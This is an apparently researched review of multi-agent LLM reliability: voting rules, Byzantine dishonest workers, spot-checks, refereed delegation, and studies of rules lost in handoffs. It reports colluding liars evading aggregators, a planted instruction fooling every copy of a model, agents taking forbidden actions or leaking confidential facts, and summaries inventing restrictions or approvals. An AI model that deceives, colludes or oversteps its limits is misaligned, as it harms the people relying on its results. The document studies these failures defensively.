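Agreement rates also cannot show whether workers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time or wrong that often, because the rates are the same in both cases. The user has to either assume that most workers do better than chance or supply some known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels as the starting point for combining the labels of two language models. For a company with many past vendor reviews, a few hundred checked cases would also show whether its workers make the same mistakes as one another.

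### Stopping when one answer leads by k votes

A panel of fixed size uses as many votes on an easy question as on a hard one. The merger can instead collect votes one at a time and stop as soon as one answer leads by k votes.

The success rate of this rule has a short derivation. Suppose there are two answers and each vote is independently right with probability p. Any sequence of votes that ends in success contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now reverse every vote. The result is a sequence that ends in failure, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first is larger than the second by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, whatever w is. Every success pairs with exactly one failure in this way, and the voting is certain to end eventually, so

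P(correct) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With workers that are right 70% of the time and k = 3, the rule gives the right answer 92.7% of the time and uses 6.4 votes on average. A fixed panel needs 11 workers to reach 92.2%.

The difference matters most in long jobs. If a job has a million steps, one wrong step ruins the whole job, and a single vote is right 99% of the time, then the chance of finishing correctly without voting is 0.99^1,000,000, which is effectively zero.

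| Required lead k | Chance that a given step goes wrong | Chance that the whole job is right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | effectively zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Each vote added to the required lead, k, makes an error 99 times rarer. A job with 99 times as many steps would therefore need only one more vote of lead, and in general k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

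A single difficult step can cancel the gains from voting. Suppose that on one step out of the million, workers are right only 40% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer. Requiring a three-vote lead then gets that step right 23% of the time. Raising the required lead, k, to 4 lowers this to 16%, because a larger lead makes the more common answer more likely to win, and here that answer is wrong.

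### MAKER and the million-step puzzle

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule in a system called MAKER. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the announcement by Cognizant, the technology company whose laboratory led the work.

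MAKER gives each move to new agents that have seen none of the earlier work. They receive a handoff record containing the strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the position of every disk. Each agent returns the next move and the resulting positions, and two answers count as the same vote only if both parts match exactly. The winning answer goes into the next record.

Meyerson and colleagues first tried several models on a sample of steps and projected the total cost of using each. Of the proprietary models, o3-mini made the fewest mistakes and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token (the unit of text by which companies charge). A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, fell between these two in accuracy and price but was the cheapest for the whole job, and choosing it saved thousands of dollars. They required a lead of three votes, which is enough for a 95% chance of success,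 according to the formula, if single answers are right at least 99.6% of the time. The run took more than three million model calls, and every move was correct.

Before counting votes, MAKER uses ordinary code to reject any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, for example by listing a disk twice, and then queries the model again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, its answers tend to become long and circular. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

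Removing the long answers hardly changed the average accuracy because there were so few of them. The main benefit was fewer shared mistakes. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both be wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. When the researchers allowed long answers and repaired faulty formats, they counted many more such steps, and discarding the suspect answers removed some of them. In an earlier trial, gpt-4.1-mini answered the same 10,000 steps twice and never got a step wrong both times, but a sample that small can easily miss problems that affect only a few steps in a million.

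One step needed 18 votes. The agents should have moved disk 2, but some read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 instead. In the published examples, two agents chose this same illegal move but recorded the resulting positions differently, so the exact-match rule counted their votes as different answers. Voting on the move alone would have counted them together. The correct answer still won, and Meyerson and colleagues treat the step as a reason to develop better ways of preventing shared errors.

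The low cost depends on dividing the job into single moves. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves and got each one right 99% of the time, it would produce a fully correct sequence about once in 23,000 attempts. The merger would have to collect a huge number of answers before enough of them matched. The cost of a reliable result grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent, according to the formula of Meyerson and colleagues.

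Few jobs divide as neatly as this puzzle, in which every move has one correct answer, a short record contains everything the next agent needs, and a program can compare two answers character by character. The prompt also supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could have done the same; they chose the puzzle to test reliability over many steps. Their smaller experiment used multiplication, which also has exact answers, but there the gpt-4.1-mini agents divided up the problems themselves and voted on the divisions as well as the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

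The vendor job does not divide this way. If the company held a separate vote on each worker's part, both votes could be unanimous and the engineers could still enter the network too early. Neither group would have voted on the rule connecting the access date to the review date.

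## What can be guaranteed when some workers are dishonest

Condorcet's formula gives each worker a fixed chance of being right, but a liar can choose when to lie and can coordinate with other liars. Guarantees against dishonest workers therefore assume that at most f workers are Byzantine. The question is then how many workers the company needs for the result to be right whatever the liars do.

### Voting with a trusted merger

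Suppose the merger is ordinary code that the company controls, at most f workers are dishonest, and every honest worker gives the same correct answer about whether the vendor passed its review. The merger accepts an answer once f + 1 workers have given it. At least one of them must be honest, so the answer is right. The honest workers must be able to reach f + 1 votes without the dishonest workers, so the company needs 2f + 1 workers in total.

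A merger that decides by majority vote needs three workers to tolerate one liar, because the two honest workers outvote the third. With only two workers, it may receive one "passed" and one "not passed" and cannot tell which is the lie. To tolerate two liars, it needs five workers, because four could split two against two, and among three the liars would outvote the honest worker.

*Volunteer Computing* (Sarmenta, 2001) describes a merger that stops collecting answers as soon as enough of them match, so a panel of five often needs only three. The thesis also shows that when nobody can limit the number of liars on a panel, the merger can accept a false answer even if it requires six matching answers. This happens more than 1% of the time if a fifth of a large pool colludes and the merger draws workers from it at random.

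Honest workers may also disagree with one another. The merger can then require the winning answer to lead by more than f votes. Liars can add at most f votes to a lead, so the answer must also be ahead among the honest workers. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) audited their own voting protocol and found a failure that this rule would have prevented. Eight honest agents had split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence" for a claim about the climate. Two Byzantine agents voted "support", which tied the vote at five all. The protocol's published tie-break order favoured "support", so it certified the answer of the honest minority.

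Requiring a lead of three votes, one more than the number of liars, rules this out, but the system then abstains more often. In 50 test tasks, the share that ended in a decision fell from 90% to 72% when the liars voted without seeing the honest votes, and from 92% to 64% when they saw them first.

### Agreement without a trusted merger

Agents from several companies may have no party they all trust to merge their reports, so each has to collect the reports and decide for itself. A liar can then tell different agents different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a commander sending an order to lieutenants, where any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. It requires that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and that they obey the commander's order if the commander is loyal.

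Three agents cannot meet both conditions if one of them may lie. Let a review agent report to an access agent and a contract agent, which then compare what they heard. Suppose the access agent hears "passed" from the review agent, while the contract agent claims to have heard "not passed". There are two possibilities:

- The contract agent is lying. The review agent is honest, so the access agent must act on "passed".
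- The review agent is lying and told the two agents different things. The access agent has received exactly the same messages, so it again acts on "passed". By the same reasoning, the contract agent acts on "not passed".

In the second case, the access agent lets the engineers in while the contract agent refuses to sign.

A fourth agent solves the problem. The three receivers tell one another what they heard, and each takes the majority. If the review agent is honest and one receiver lies, each honest receiver has two true reports and one false one. If the review agent is the liar, all three receivers are honest and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

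In general, tolerating f liars with unsigned messages requires at least 3f + 1 agents. Six agents cannot tolerate two liars, for example. If they could, three agents could tolerate one liar by each simulating two of the six, which is impossible. The number of messages also grows quickly, because agents have to relay reports of reports. Four agents with one possible liar exchange nine messages, and seven agents with two possible liars exchange 156.

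Signatures make the problem easier. If the review agent signs both "passed" and "not passed", the receivers can show each other the two signed reports. Both then know that it lied and can fall back on a default such as "no access". Lamport and colleagues prove that their method works for any number of dishonest agents if signatures cannot be forged and agents can detect a missing message. If the network may delay messages for an unknown time, agents cannot tell a silent liar from a slow connection, and the 3f + 1 bound applies even with signatures. Signatures also do not change the 2f + 1 rule. They can establish what each of four workers reported, but if two of them lied, the vote is still tied.

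All these results concern agreement, and agents can agree on something false. If the review agent tells everyone that the vendor passed when the vendor did not, every condition holds and the engineers get in. Similarly, Lamport and colleagues note that when a sensor is faulty, their method can ensure only that all processors use the same reading, so they recommend several separate sensors for important inputs. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that orders the deletion of a folder called "active" without realising that it holds a database's only usable restore points. A consensus protocol would carry out the deletion on every machine.

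### Averages that resist an extreme lie

Some answers are numbers, and honest workers rarely return exactly the same estimate. Suppose five workers estimate how many days the security review will take. The honest ones answer 10, 11, 12 and 14, which average 11.75, and the fifth lies. The merger could combine the answers in four ways:

- The *mean* adds up all five and divides by five.
- The *median* is the middle answer.
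- A *trimmed mean* drops the f highest and f lowest answers and averages the rest.
- *Krum*, a rule from distributed machine learning, picks the answer with the closest neighbours. For each answer, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, which here means two, and selects the answer with the smallest total.

| Method | Fifth worker says 500 | Fifth worker says 10 |
|---|---|---|
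| Mean | 109.4 | 11.4 |
| Median | 12 | 11 |
| Trimmed mean | 12.3 | 11 |
| Krum | 11 | 10 |

One false answer of 500 badly distorts the mean but barely affects the other three. A false answer of 10 looks honest, and Krum selects it because an honest worker also answered 10, which also keeps the damage small here. But Xu and Ounis point to a machine learning attack, "A Little Is Enough", in which a few colluding participants defeat distance-based rules by keeping their answers within the normal spread of honest ones.

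When proposals contain several settings, taking the median of each setting separately can produce a combination that no worker proposed. Suppose the vendor needs exactly one of three servers open, and three honest workers each propose a different one. For each server, two workers propose "closed" and one proposes "open", so the medians leave all three closed. Krum avoids this by always returning one worker's complete proposal, although that worker may be dishonest.

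### Spot-checks and earned credibility

Volunteer computing had to deal with dishonest workers long before language models existed. Projects such as SETI@home sent pieces of a huge calculation to the home computers of strangers, any of whom could return invented results. Sending every job to several volunteers and taking a vote can guard against this, but it at least doubles the work.

Sarmenta proposed *spot-checking*, a method that requires less computation. The project mixes in some jobs with known or checkable answers. If a worker fails one, the project discards all of that worker's results and bars it from returning.

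Suppose a worker handles 100 vendor reviews and lies in 20% of them, and the company checks each review with a probability of 10%. Each review then has a 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% chance of exposing the worker, so the worker escapes detection with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The table shows how the outcome changes with the rate of lying. The last column gives the average number of false results the company keeps, counting zero when it catches the worker.

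| Share of reviews with a lie | Worker escapes detection | False results kept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 37% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 13% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0.003% | 0.003 |

A worker therefore does the most damage by lying about one time in ten. Sarmenta proves that if the company checks a share q of the jobs, a saboteur that cheats at a constant rate leaves fewer than 1/(qe) false results on average, where e is about 2.718. With q = 10%, the limit is 3.7, however many jobs the worker does. This limit is good for a project that can tolerate a few errors among thousands of jobs, but a single false review could let an attacker into the company's network.

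The method depends on barring the workers it catches. Because new copies of an agent are easy to start, a saboteur may be able to return under a new name, lie on one job and leave before anyone checks it. Workers must also be unable to tell which jobs are checks. Sarmenta notes that spot-checks work badly when nearly every correct answer is the same. If almost all vendors pass their reviews, a worker that always reports "passed" will survive most checks, so the company needs test cases in which the vendor failed.

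Sarmenta combined duplicate jobs and spot-checks in a system of *credibility*, an estimate of the probability that a result is correct. In one example, up to a fifth of the workers may be dishonest and the system accepts results with a credibility of at least 0.999. A new worker starts at 0.8, rises to 0.967 after six passed checks, and reaches 0.999 after 200. The system then accepts that worker's results without having a second worker repeat the job. If a worker with six passed checks and one with 125 agree, their answer reaches 0.9992, even if a third worker with three passed checks disagrees.

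This concentrates the duplicated work on doubtful results. Sarmenta simulated a pool in which a fifth of the workers were saboteurs, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*. To reduce the error rate to one in a million, the credibility system needed about three times the original computing time, whereas simple voting would have needed more than 32 times. But the credibility formulas assume a constant rate of cheating, so they don't protect against a worker that starts lying only after passing 200 checks.

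### When one honest worker is enough

A company can tolerate more liars if it can check the steps of a computation as well as the result. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed how a weak client can get the right answer from several powerful servers as long as one of them is honest. The approach is called *refereed delegation*. With two servers it works as follows:

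1. Both servers run the same program on the same input. If their outputs match, the client accepts the result.
2. If the outputs differ, a referee, who may be the client, asks each server for a hash of the program's state at the halfway point. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
3. If the hashes match, the servers first diverged in the second half. Otherwise they diverged in the first half. The referee halves that part again and repeats the comparison.
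4. Eventually a single step remains. The servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The referee runs that step and rejects any server that got it wrong.

For a program with a million steps, the referee needs about 20 rounds of halving and runs only one step itself. With more than two servers, the referee can settle disagreements one pair of servers at a time, and an honest server never loses.

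*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural networks. Its referee narrows a dispute to one training or inference step, then to one mathematical operation within that step, such as multiplying two matrices. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The servers' results must match bit for bit, and ensuring this added 98% to the running time of Llama-8B on one type of graphics processor. Cryptographic proofs need only one server but take at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

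If every server returns the same false result, no dispute reaches the referee, so Arun and colleagues warn against choosing providers that might collude or that share a data centre. The method guarantees only that a server ran the chosen model correctly. If the model runs correctly but mixes up two vendors with similar names, the referee will confirm the wrong answer.

### How language models strain the assumptions

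**Honest workers may word the same finding differently**, so exact matching can treat them as disagreeing. Xu and Ounis compared meanings instead. They converted each agent's explanation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and accepted explanations within 0.65 radians of the group's centre. But a tenth of the honest explanations were at least 0.99 radians from the centre, so this test rejected them. It also accepted 90% of the attacks that kept the majority's verdict, falsified the reasoning and tried to avoid detection.

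A stricter output format reduced the spread of honest answers about twentyfold without bringing the attacks any closer to those answers. The pilots were small, with 40 attacks in the first and eight tasks in the second, but the results suggest that it is better to ask each worker for a verdict, a date and a register entry than for a paragraph. The merger can then compare the fields exactly.

Refereed delegation needs even closer agreement, but the same model can give different outputs for the same input. *DiFR* (2025) explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the result, and that order can depend on how busy the server is. Special software can remove the variation if the hardware and the rest of the system stay fixed. For mixed hardware, *TAO* (2025) proposes accepting small differences within calculated error limits. Neither approach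 helps if two workers disagree over what a contract clause means, because the referee has no agreed computation to rerun.

Lamport and colleagues assume that honest workers, their "loyal generals", carry out the algorithm correctly. A language model asked to relay messages and count votes may make mistakes in doing so. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), one Byzantine agent was enough to break agreement among Qwen3 agents. Ordinary code can relay the messages and count the votes, so that the model only has to supply its answer.

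**No more than f workers fail.** He and Yu object that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures, which is unsafe for validators from the same model family. The theorems themselves require only a limit on the number of failures, but independence is the usual reason to expect that limit to hold. If five copies of one model read a document with a planted instruction and all obey it, f is five and the panel needs six more workers that are not fooled. He and Yu therefore require validators from different model families. Without better evidence, they treat validators from the same family as likely to fail together.

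**Voting and robust averages can discount an honest worker.** Both give less weight to a worker that disagrees with the others. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, point out that an honest specialist may disagree because it saw evidence that the others did not. They gave several Qwen3-4B agents different parts of the evidence for each question, and a coordinator combined the agents' internal states. For 10 of the 21 questions that the system had answered correctly, removing one essential specialist changed the answer.

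In the vendor job, four workers might read the contract and the vendor's website and find no problem, while a fifth reads an incident report and finds a recent breach. A majority vote would overrule the only worker that knew about the breach. To protect that finding with the 2f + 1 rule, the company would have to give the incident report to at least three workers, and do the same for every other specialist's evidence. That would triple the work and tolerate only one dishonest worker in each group.

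## Experiments on requirements that get lost in a handoff

Even if every worker is honest, the vendor's engineers can enter the network too early if the rule about the security review never reaches the agent that opens the accounts. Three studies from 2026 tried to produce such failures without an attacker.

### Mentioning a requirement and keeping it binding

A record can still mention a requirement that no longer binds the next agent. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the gradual loss of a rule's force "constraint drift". Sun and colleagues measured this loss at a single handoff, using what they call a *blocker*, an unmet condition that rules out an action until someone meets it. In the vendor job, the blocker's four parts are the *stop status* (no remote access yet), the *prerequisite* (a completed security review),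 the *owner* (the security team) and the *fallback* (signing the contract without remote access).

Each test run used three separate model calls. The first, the reviewer, read the full policy and identified the blocker. The second wrote the handoff record. The third, the executor, read the record without seeing the policy and chose from a fixed list of actions. The main experiment had 1,296 runs with MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran both with and without extended reasoning. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every run, so any loss happened after that step.

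Sun and colleagues varied the conditions under which the second call wrote the record, and tested five ways of weakening a blocker. They call a record "deactivated" if it omits the blocker, postpones it or turns it into a caveat. Each row of the table pools 72 or 120 runs across all six model configurations. Where they tested several versions of a method, the table shows the version with the most deactivated records.

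| How the record treats the blocker | Deactivated records | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| *Ownership deferral:* leaves the missing approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| *Compression:* shortens the account over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| *Convergence:* follows earlier notes that keep calling the risk low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| *Plan assimilation:* treats the blocker as an adjustment to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
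| *Precedent substitution:* cites a similar past case in place of approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| *Control:* carries the blocker forward unchanged | 0% | 0% |

Repeated compression damaged nearly every record but led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. In one example of deferral, an old memory note came to look like authorisation, and the executor became responsible for checking it, though no approver was named. In a separate test, light summarising deactivated a quarter of the records but caused no forbidden actions, so a company that looked only at its agents' actions would not have noticed the problem.

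These percentages measure outcomes after a record is written under such pressure, not how often agents defer or compress in ordinary work. The repeated compression was simulated, with one model response producing all the stages. The executor had instructions to treat the record as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it, which makes a weakened rule more dangerous than it would be with an agent that asks questions. A small test in two real agent toolkits gave similar results. Ownership deferral led to forbidden actions in six of eight runs in AutoGen and five of eight in LangGraph.

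### Repairing the record or restraining the next agent

Sun and colleagues then tested each remedy on 64 handoff records, nearly all of them damaged, with two executors, for a total of 128 runs per remedy. Some remedies changed the record, and others only gave the executor new instructions.

| Remedy | Executor recognises the blocker | Forbidden actions | Records still deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|
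| None | 6.2% | 85.2% | 95.3% |
| Restore all four parts of the blocker | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask the executor to check for visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| Require explicit authorisation before acting | 85.9% | 0% | 95.3% |

The authorisation prompts worked because an executor that looks for permission and finds none has a reason to stop, however the missing approval is described in the record. They did not change the record itself. Suppose the access worker has such a prompt and refuses to open the accounts. The contract worker, which has no such prompt, reads in the same record that the review is "a formality" and sends the vendor a contract that promises access on 1 March. The record may also omit who can approve the access, so the access worker knows that it must stop but not whom to ask.

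Another test added the four parts one at a time to newly written records, with 64 runs per version. Adding only the stop status reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite reduced them to 73.4%. In the vendor's case, "no remote access yet" would prevent far more forbidden actions than "security review outstanding". The next agent still needs the prerequisite to know when the prohibition ends.

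The perfect score for the full repair is less impressive because the researchers already knew the correct blocker and inserted it. Where they added the fallback, they also made it the record's recommended action. The executor therefore had explicit instructions to follow. A working system would have to recover the missing parts, most obviously from the original request or policy, since signing the record would not restore them.

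### Facts survive a summary better than limits on their use

Some requirements restrict what an agent may say. For example, an employee might tell a scheduling agent about an appointment with an immigration lawyer and ask it to tell the meeting coordinator only that the employee is unavailable. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 such scenarios in fields such as human resources, medical administration and customer support. One model turned each conversation into a handoff record. GPT-5.5 Thinking then judged how well the record kept the facts needed for the task and the limits on using sensitive information. Each item scored 1 if preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if omitted.

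| Model writing the record | Limits, ordinary record | Limits, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| A flagship model, not named | not reported | 0.53 | 0.98 |

In the 25-word summaries, the first three models omitted between 25% and 39% of the limits entirely but never omitted a needed fact. Limits that had to be inferred scored lowest. Statements such as "Alex told me this privately" scored 0.29 with GPT-5-mini and 0.08 with DeepSeek-R1-32B, while explicit restrictions on the audience scored about 0.81 with both.

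The scenarios are somewhat biased towards the facts. The conversations average only 29 words and usually contain one needed fact and two limits. Wang and colleagues chose facts that the next agent needed to do its job, so a summary that dropped the fact would be useless, while one that dropped a limit would still look good. But they found the same pattern in 493 agent traces from PrivacyLens, a dataset built by other researchers, where the limits scored only 0.28 in compressed summaries and the facts scored 0.95.

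The researchers changed the label on the limits from "context" to "instructions" to test whether models drop limits because they mistake them for background. The scores barely changed. Telling the models more forcefully to prioritise the limits raised Qwen3-32B's score by about 0.13 but did not reliably help DeepSeek-R1-32B.

### How explicit a limit has to be

Losing a limit matters only if the next agent reveals the sensitive fact. To test whether it does, Wang and colleagues put the fact in every record and varied only the wording of the limit. The next agent then wrote for an audience that should not learn the fact. Each figure below is the number of outputs, out of 48, that leaked it.

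| Wording of the limit | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| States that the fact is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose", followed by the fact | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Leaks drop most between the second and third rows, where the wording first identifies disclosure as the thing to avoid. "Use discretion" does not say what the agent should do. These counts include only exact phrases and listed synonyms. A model judge that also looked for paraphrases found the same sharp drop but more leaks, for example eight instead of two when GPT-5-mini had read that the fact was confidential.

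If a limit is missing, the next agent is unlikely to add it. The researchers read 40 handoff records written from conversations with no mention of privacy, and only three contained any restriction on the sensitive fact.

Wang and colleagues also tried writing the limits as an *allowlist*, which leaves less to interpretation because each fact carries a field listing the audiences allowed to see it. With correct allowlists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked nothing in 48 outputs each, and Qwen3-32B leaked four times. When the researchers reversed the permissions but kept the structure, the three models leaked 44, 38 and 35 times, about as often as with no limit. With 5% of the audience labels wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked twice and DeepSeek-R1-32B three times; with 30% wrong, they leaked 11 and 15 times.

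The researchers built the correct allowlists from their own answer key, so the result is a best case. A deployed agent would have to infer the permitted audiences from the conversation, and errors would arise at that step. The allowlist also did no better than a clear sentence. In the same test, a record with an explicit written limit led to no leaks with GPT-5-mini and one leak with each of the other two models. The experiment is good evidence for stating limits correctly and explicitly, but it gives only weak support for any particular format.

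Deleting the secret afterwards is less reliable. When code removed every forbidden phrase from the records of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, no exact phrase leaked in 288 outputs from each. But two outside readers checked a sample of 130 outputs and agreed that ten still gave the secret away. One output left out the words "lost their job" but warned the reader not to share the person's "employment status".

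### A single agent also leaks

Handoffs were not the only cause of these leaks. When Wang and colleagues gave one agent the whole conversation with the limits intact, GPT-5-mini still leaked in 20 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 11. In the matching two-agent test, where the record contained the secret and an explicit limit, GPT-5-mini leaked twice and DeepSeek-R1-32B once.

The single agent had to pick the limits out of a conversation, while the second agent received a record that stated them outright. Because the two tests differ in wording as well as in the number of agents, they do not show that a handoff makes agents safer. The control does show that removing the handoff is not enough. Models can also stop following rules within one long conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models and found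 that obedience to "do not" rules fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth.

In a longer chain of agents, the frequency of leaks is a poor measure of whether the limits were passed on. Wang and colleagues passed records through three handoffs in which each agent recalled only part of the stored text. Between the first record and the third, the score for limits fell by 0.38 with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. But leaks sometimes became rarer, because the later summaries had dropped the secret along with the limit.

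### One agent, a pipeline and an orchestrator

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) kept the task and the model the same and changed only how the agents divided the work. Their tasks come from a bank's checks on new customers. They generated 100 variants from five basic cases by changing details such as nationality and ownership share. In some variants, reducing a holding company's stake from 26% to 24% reverses the correct decision.

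The single agent handled each case from start to finish. In the pipeline, one agent talked to the customer, a second did the research and a third made the decision, with each passing only a summary to the next. The orchestrator assigned work to subagents with limited tools and saw only their written reports. All three arrangements had the same tools, and every agent had the full text of the bank's policy.

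The main measure was whether a fact one agent discovered reached the agent that needed it. The table covers the hardest cases, where the fact had to cross two handoffs, and counts only runs in which an agent discovered the fact.

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 lost (0%) | 9 of 16 lost (56%) | 22 of 26 lost (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 lost (0%) | 1 of 30 lost (3%) | 1 of 18 lost (6%) |

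The single agent's losses are zero by definition, because it has no handoff. The gap between the two models is large enough to be meaningful despite the small samples, but the difference between 3% and 6% for gpt-4.1-mini is not, since each figure represents one lost fact. The method may also overstate the losses, because it searches the summaries for set keywords and could miss a paraphrase.

In two of the cases, losing a fact led to opposite errors. In the first, a company applying for an account has a hidden owner, whom the bank must identify, screen and report to a senior reviewer. Under the orchestrator, Qwen2.5-32B discovered the relevant fact in 10 of 25 runs but lost it in eight of those ten. The owner then went unscreened, and the case was not escalated when it should have been. In the second, a customer has the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public office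 requires extra checks, but a different date of birth and nationality. The agents discovered the mismatch in 16 runs but lost it in 14 of them. Without it, the match looked genuine, and the deciding agent escalated a case it should have approved.

A company cannot fix this by telling its agents to be more cautious. If they escalated whenever they were unsure, they would catch the hidden owner but also flag more innocent customers. Similarly, in the vendor job, an agent that never learns of the review opens the accounts too early, while one that never learns that the vendor has passed it keeps the engineers out for no reason.

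With Qwen2.5-32B, dividing the work also helped agents uncover important facts. The orchestrator's agents did so in 27 of 100 runs, compared with 16 for the single agent, apparently because the orchestrator's assignments prompted more specific questions. However, they then lost those facts in 22 of the 27 runs.

Li and Wang acknowledge a serious weakness. Only 8 of the 596 runs in the main experiment finished the task, broke no critical rule and made the right decision about escalation. The single agent did badly too, so the study can show that facts disappear between agents but not how many good outcomes this prevents. Measuring that would require a model that usually succeeds when it works alone.

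### Requirements that nobody set

Handoffs can also add rules. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied *compaction*, in which an agent that is running out of space summarises its work and continues from the summary. This resembles a handoff because the agent that continues knows only what the summary contains. In one set of tests, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained a restriction that did not exist. False approvals appeared in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's. Some of these came from summaries that included a person's permission but left out its later withdrawal.

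False approvals were rare but did harm. When Chu replaced them with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. The entire drop came from gpt-oss-20b. Chu pooled these runs after seeing the results, so the figure needs a fresh test. The evidence on how to prevent invented restrictions is stronger, because Chu specified the test in advance. Chu replaced a vague sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one explaining that only the rules or the user's request can require approval. The share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% across the two models. In these tasks, the written rules named every approval that was needed. If a company leaves some of its rules unwritten, the same sentence could stop agents from asking for approval when they should.

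### Whether better models remove the problem

The results from *Governance at the Boundary* suggest that better models write much better handoff records. Other experiments give a less tidy picture. Sun and colleagues report separate figures for each model, averaged over all conditions, including those that kept the blocker intact:

| Model | Deactivated records | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
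| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16.2% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no extended reasoning | 70.4% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extended reasoning | 64.8% | 58.3% |

The larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far worse than both. Extended reasoning slightly reduced the damage to its records but increased the forbidden actions. In a smaller panel of 68 runs per configuration, GPT-5.4 deactivated 2.9% of records without extended reasoning and 17.6% with it. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the flagship model kept no more of the limits in 25 words than the smaller models did.

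Part of the explanation is that copying and summarising are different tasks. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave models short briefs of 12 facts, including deadlines and prohibitions, and told each model to pass on the complete brief. After six handoffs, a strong commercial model kept at least 97.3% of the facts, whatever the format, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, kept between 61% and 82%. A capable model can copy a rule almost perfectly when that is its job. Zeng limits the finding to faithful copying. The test measured whether a reader could still recover each fact, not whether the next agent would obey a prohibition.

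Even a strong model may leave a rule out of a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested compaction with seven models, giving each a rule and later a request that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs overall. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The summaries were deliberately short, and each model's figure is based on 27 runs.

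Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's (15 runs each). A company that pays for a strong model to open the accounts and a cheap one to write the handoff records could therefore lose much of the strong model's benefit.

The type of rule also mattered. Compaction increased violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. Models refuse to reveal a customer's social security number whether or not the summary includes that rule, but they don't learn from training that this company reviews its vendors before giving them network access.

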